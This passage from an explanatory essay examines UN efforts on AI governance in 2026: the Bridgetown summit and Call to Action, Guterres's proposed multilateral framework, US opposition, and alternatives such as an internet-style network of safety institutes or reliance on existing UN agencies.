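Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organizers planned no negotiated outcome and excluded military AI. The meeting focused on countries that do not build advanced AI but may suffer from it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

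The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The call does not commit anyone to a specific sum. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share.

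At the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Countries would use the framework to build their own systems for AI safety. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill had said three days earlier.

It is hard to see how independent oversight would work on that basis, because an overseer without a treaty could examine only what governments and companies chose to show it, and could respond to a refusal only by making it public. The November 2027 deadline is more realistic because the framework is so modest. It falls during the Assembly session that will review the panel and the Dialogue, so governments could settle all three together. Guterres's term ends before then, in December 2026, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future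 of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical to whether the UN keeps its leading role on AI.

### American opposition

The United States objects in principle to UN control of AI. Before the vote on the panel, its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

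President Trump went further in September, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States completely rejected any attempt to build a global system for controlling superintelligence. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he saw no grounds for pausing development and wanted each country to make its own rules and improve its ability to understand and use the technology. But the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the UN that week to set controls, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

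The argument about the UN's mandate is weak. The panel cannot regulate anything, and an AI system that could attack other countries' hospitals or power grids would concern peace and security, which the American representative herself counted among the UN's core missions. The argument about competition is more serious. American companies develop most of the leading models, so a worldwide limit would hurt the United States more than almost any other country. The country would also have to trust that China was obeying the limit.

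Supporters of global rules reply that no country can protect itself alone. Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, told the Assembly that AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Balakrishnan compared common rules to traffic lights, which let people drive fast with confidence. The comparison suits countries that mainly buy and use AI, but is less convincing to a government that believes it is winning a race and sees the rules as a way for others to catch up.

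The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses it, because nobody can yet ask Chinese companies to open their data centers to UN inspectors.

A majority of the General Assembly could create another advisory body despite American opposition, as the vote of 117 to 2 shows, but it could not make the United States admit inspectors. Oweke calls winning over the American government "an extremely uphill task". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, regards binding global frameworks as essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

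### A network instead of an overseer

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, supports most of the Call but doubts that the world needs a new global institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) worries that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. He thinks the remedy is to build expertise in many countries and connect it.

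Komaitis's model is internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was badly coordinated. The United States then set up a center to handle such incidents, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them created FIRST, a forum through which teams share information across borders. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop in the same way. An evaluation in Nairobi should be comparable with one in London, and a researcher in Kenya may notice problems with local languages that a laboratory in California would miss.

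This plan could begin without a treaty, and American opposition would not stop it. But security teams usually want the same thing, to close the hole that an attacker used, whereas an AI institute might conclude that a company should stop a profitable project. The network could publish that conclusion, but only a government could enforce it. Institutes would also need access to unreleased models, which the company or its home government could refuse.

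Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. He takes this as a reason to spread expertise, but the concentration also makes a single inspectorate more practical, since it would have only a handful of developers to watch. His network would need common standards and a way to accredit institutes, so someone would have to do part of the work that the Call gives to the new institution. The disagreement is mainly about whether a central body should also summon governments in an emergency, and whether it might later acquire the power to give orders.

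### Using the agencies that already exist

Ryan Nabil, a policy researcher in Washington, made an earlier case against a single agency in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, around the time the UN set up an advisory body on AI in late 2023. He argues that AI causes problems too different for one body to handle. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights and unequal access for development policy. He would have existing UN agencies deal with each problem in its own field, mostly through voluntary frameworks and technical standards.

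Nabil also doubts that governments could agree on what a single agency should prevent. China, Russia and the United States all tend to regard the spread of nuclear weapons as harmful, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. In a 2023 UN vote on a non-binding resolution about autonomous weapons, India and Russia were among five countries opposed, and China was among eight that abstained. He expects even less agreement on risks that are harder to define.

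Much of Nabil's criticism is an objection to an agency without a specific mandate. The institution in the Call would be narrower than the body he criticizes, because it would deal only with frontier models. Political attention has also grown. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. But his point about disagreement has held up well, since neither the United States nor China signed the Call at its launch, even though it only asked them to explore an idea.

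The ITU, an existing UN agency, adopted a standard for testing large AI models in March 2025. The standard's supporters, led by a research academy with Chinese state backing, are now turning it into a testing system for use around the world. Working through existing agencies therefore moves the contest between the great powers into technical committees, where governments that send few experts have little influence.

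Existing agencies also compete with each other. Oweke describes UN bodies fighting over mandates and lobbying governments as donations shrink. Partly for this reason, governments refused to let the UN's technology office run the panel's secretariat alone, and instead spread the work across several agencies. None of these agencies has the power to inspect an AI company, so verification would need a new treaty, with or without a new agency.

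Nabil accepted that some problems may eventually require new institutions, but wanted the UN to concentrate on clearer dangers while the long-term risks were still disputed. The UN's panel has since warned that if governments wait for clear evidence, it could be too late for them to act.
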